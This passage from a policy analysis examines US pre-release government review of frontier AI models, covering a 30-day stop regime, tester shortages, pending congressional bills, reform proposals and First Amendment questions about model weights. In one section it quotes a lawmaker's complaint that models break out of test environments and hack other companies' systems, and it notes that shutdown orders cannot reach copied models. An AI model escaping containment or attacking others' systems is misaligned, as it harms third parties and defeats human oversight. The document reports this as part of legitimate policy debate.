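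If the company disagrees and plans to release the model anyway, the official signs a finding and the stop begins on day 30. The government goes to court by day 33, and the judge rules by day 44. If the judge agrees with the government, the model stays off the market until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. If the judge sides with the company, the mistaken stop has delayed the release by at most 14 days, costing the company up to $140 million at the $10 million a day used in the earlier examples.

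The judge would still depend heavily on the government's own experts. A law could reduce this dependence by letting the court appoint a specialist with a security clearance and giving one of the company's lawyers access to the evidence.

### A harmless model and too few testers

Now suppose the model is harmless but the testers are overloaded, which is a realistic worry. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies that Trump told to build the classified tests.

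Two teams that each need 15 days per model can test four models a month. If five labs each submit one model a month, the backlog grows by one model a month. Under an open-ended review, 12 models would be waiting after a year, and a new submission would wait three months for testing to begin. Under the 30-day rule, a harmless model would be released on time, but one model in five would not be tested before release.

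The testers could take the models with the highest practice scores first, so that any left untested would usually be the weakest. They should also have to publish how many models they never tested, which would give Congress a reason to pay for more staff. Discussing a framework that OpenAI proposed, the Institute for Security and Technology makes the related point that a testing requirement binds only in proportion to the tester's capacity. A shortage of testers delays every company if models can't be released without a response, but exposes the public to untested models if they can.

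### A company in dispute with the government

In the third case, a company refuses the Pentagon's contract terms and then submits a model. If officials want to punish the company by blocking the model, one of them must sign a finding that a judge will read within days. They cannot delay the start of the 30 days or hold the model back by not responding.

In the June dispute over Fable 5, that would have required officials to answer Anthropic's objections in writing and allowed a judge to examine the demonstration that David Sacks described.

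The regime cannot protect the company's government contracts. If those contracts are worth $2 billion, even a 10% risk of losing them has an expected cost of $200 million, the same as the longest stop officials could impose without a judge. The company might still agree to an unwritten request to avoid that risk. Congress could not remove this pressure entirely, because the government is entitled to choose its suppliers. But Congress could require the purchasing agency to give its own reasons for ending a contract, and forbid it to cite a refusal to take part in voluntary testing.

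### Where the regime fails

**A reckless company can skip the review.** Capping the length of a stop protects companies from coercion but weakens their reason to take part, since a 20-day stop costs less than 30 days of waiting. If the review overlapped with the company's own final tests and added only five days, taking part would cost $50 million, a quarter of the loss from a 20-day stop. Taking part would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of a stop by more than 25 percentage points. Congress could instead require submission without requiring approval, as it does for some foreign investments.

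Testing every update would overwhelm the testers, but small updates can add up. If the law exempted any update that raised the practice score by less than five points, a developer could add 40 points through ten updates of four points each without another review. To prevent this, officials would have to compare each update with the last version they tested, not the last one the company released.

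**The first dangerous release can set the standard.** Comparing a new model with those already on the market protects a company that officials have singled out. But if one lab releases a model that can do serious harm, other labs can cite it to justify releasing equally dangerous ones. Commerce accepted this risk for satellite images. For AI, the remedy would be to stop the first model too, which is possible only if the developer hosts it.

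**Some harm comes before release.** Representative Sara Jacobs has complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A review tied to public release does not cover a model that a lab is still using internally.

**An order to stop a model works only if the developer can shut it down.** The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Developers cannot do this to copies of a model on other people's computers.

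### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still add its own permit.

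Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would openly establish a licensing system by requiring developers to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That could be an improvement, since companies could see the rules and contest a refusal. But a license with no deadline for decisions could delay them more than the current system does, as encryption exporters found in the 1990s.

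The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would come close to requiring a license. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

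Under the draft's timetable, the secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Commerce could therefore halt a model before the standards for judging it took effect, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic in June. The sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those protections would need to start on the same day as the power to halt.

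The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. That version relied on audits and incident reports from the "handful of companies" building the most advanced models, in the words of a sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a voluntary federal testing program, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and requires no license, but regulators can threaten to use the power to block a model.

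An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further than any of these in one respect, because it would bar a company from selling an advanced AI system across state lines until the system met safety criteria under an Energy Department program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

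Hashim and colleagues describe no provision in the three main bills that would limit export controls. Unless Congress adds one, the Commerce Department could run the new review and, even if the developer won, still send it a letter under export control law like the one of June 12.

### Proposals to change the executive order

Several groups have suggested fixes that would not require a new license. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each partner does.

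This proposal would keep testing optional and give companies a second opinion from experts whom developers do not pay. But these research centers work under Defense Department contracts, so they would offer less reassurance to a company fighting the Pentagon. The proposal would also add a step to the review and leave export controls as they are.

In their September appeal, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might need to withhold some portions. Publication would have few drawbacks and would help smaller labs, but it would not stop officials from making requests outside the published rules.

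The Center for American Progress deals with that problem most directly. Its proposal would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. These safeguards would apply "regardless of the authority used", including export controls and any new emergency power. The administration would probably reply that a public explanation could reveal the weakness it was trying to contain. An unclassified finding with a classified annex for the judge would answer most of that objection.

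The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Does release require approval? | Who tests the model? | Could export controls still serve as an informal sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent organizations | Apparently yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | In effect, for models that must meet federal standards | Government evaluators | Apparently yes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No, but officials can block a model | Independent organizations | Apparently yes |
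| Anthropic's draft | No, and officials can block only for grave harm | Independent evaluators, whom labs may pay | Depends on whether the limit covers export law |
| Federation of American Scientists | No | Federally funded research centers | Yes |
| Center for American Progress | Not specified | Not specified | Only with disclosure and court review |

### Statute, audits or discretion

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that a voluntary system reaches only the companies willing to join it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) credits Trump's order with creating the basis for a workable system but faults it for leaving participation optional. Schiff wants independent monitors inside every AI company, and he argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can make this a general requirement.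 Anthropic's refusal to let Britain test Mythos 5.1 before release supports their argument. Their plan depends on testers who can keep up with new models and on criteria that will still make sense after the next few.

Others want testing or audits without requiring approval before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which supported the original FRONTIER Act, argued that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules and freeze them. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. This approach avoids a queue, and companies did repair flaws that voluntary testers found between 2024 and 2026. However, those repairs were mostly cheap, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up a profitable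 launch on a tester's advice. Private verifiers would also need clearances to use the government's threat information.

The White House prefers discretion to regulation. When the administration announced an industry accord in September, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October, Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

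Speed is the best argument for this approach. The auditors' deadline falls less than three months after Trump announced the force, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. But Congress has not required developers to hire auditors, so the deadline relies on companies' agreement or their fear of the government's other powers. Officials can also easily abuse their discretion in secret. The Center for American Progress imagines them approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee.

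These positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. A statute could require classified tests, allow release by default and give the executive a short emergency power. Most of the disagreement is about who should bear the risk when testing is unfinished.

### Are model weights speech?

A law that licenses AI models could also conflict with the First Amendment. The courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Researchers publish and study weights, which is a reason to protect them as appeals judges protected source code in the encryption cases. But weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument, and people mostly want them in order to run the model. A court could treat them more like Philip Karn's diskette than Daniel Bernstein's source code.

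In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections even while it is unsettled whether they are required. This is sensible because a court could strike down a law without them in the first lawsuit. The protections would also discourage officials from using safety reviews to influence a model's political answers, which the Center for American Progress fears they might do in secret.

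The 30-day regime has most of the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, including putting the burden of proof on officials. If Congress made submission mandatory, a developer who filed a complete submission might wait up to 33 days before the government went to court. That is shorter than the 50 to 57 days the Supreme Court rejected for a film in 1968, but a judge could still find it too long for someone who only wants to publish a file.

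Hosted models are easier to regulate than open-weight models, because an order to suspend a hosted model can look like an ordinary restriction on a commercial service. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Because these models cannot be recalled once published, the government can stop them only before publication, when courts are most suspicious of government restraints.
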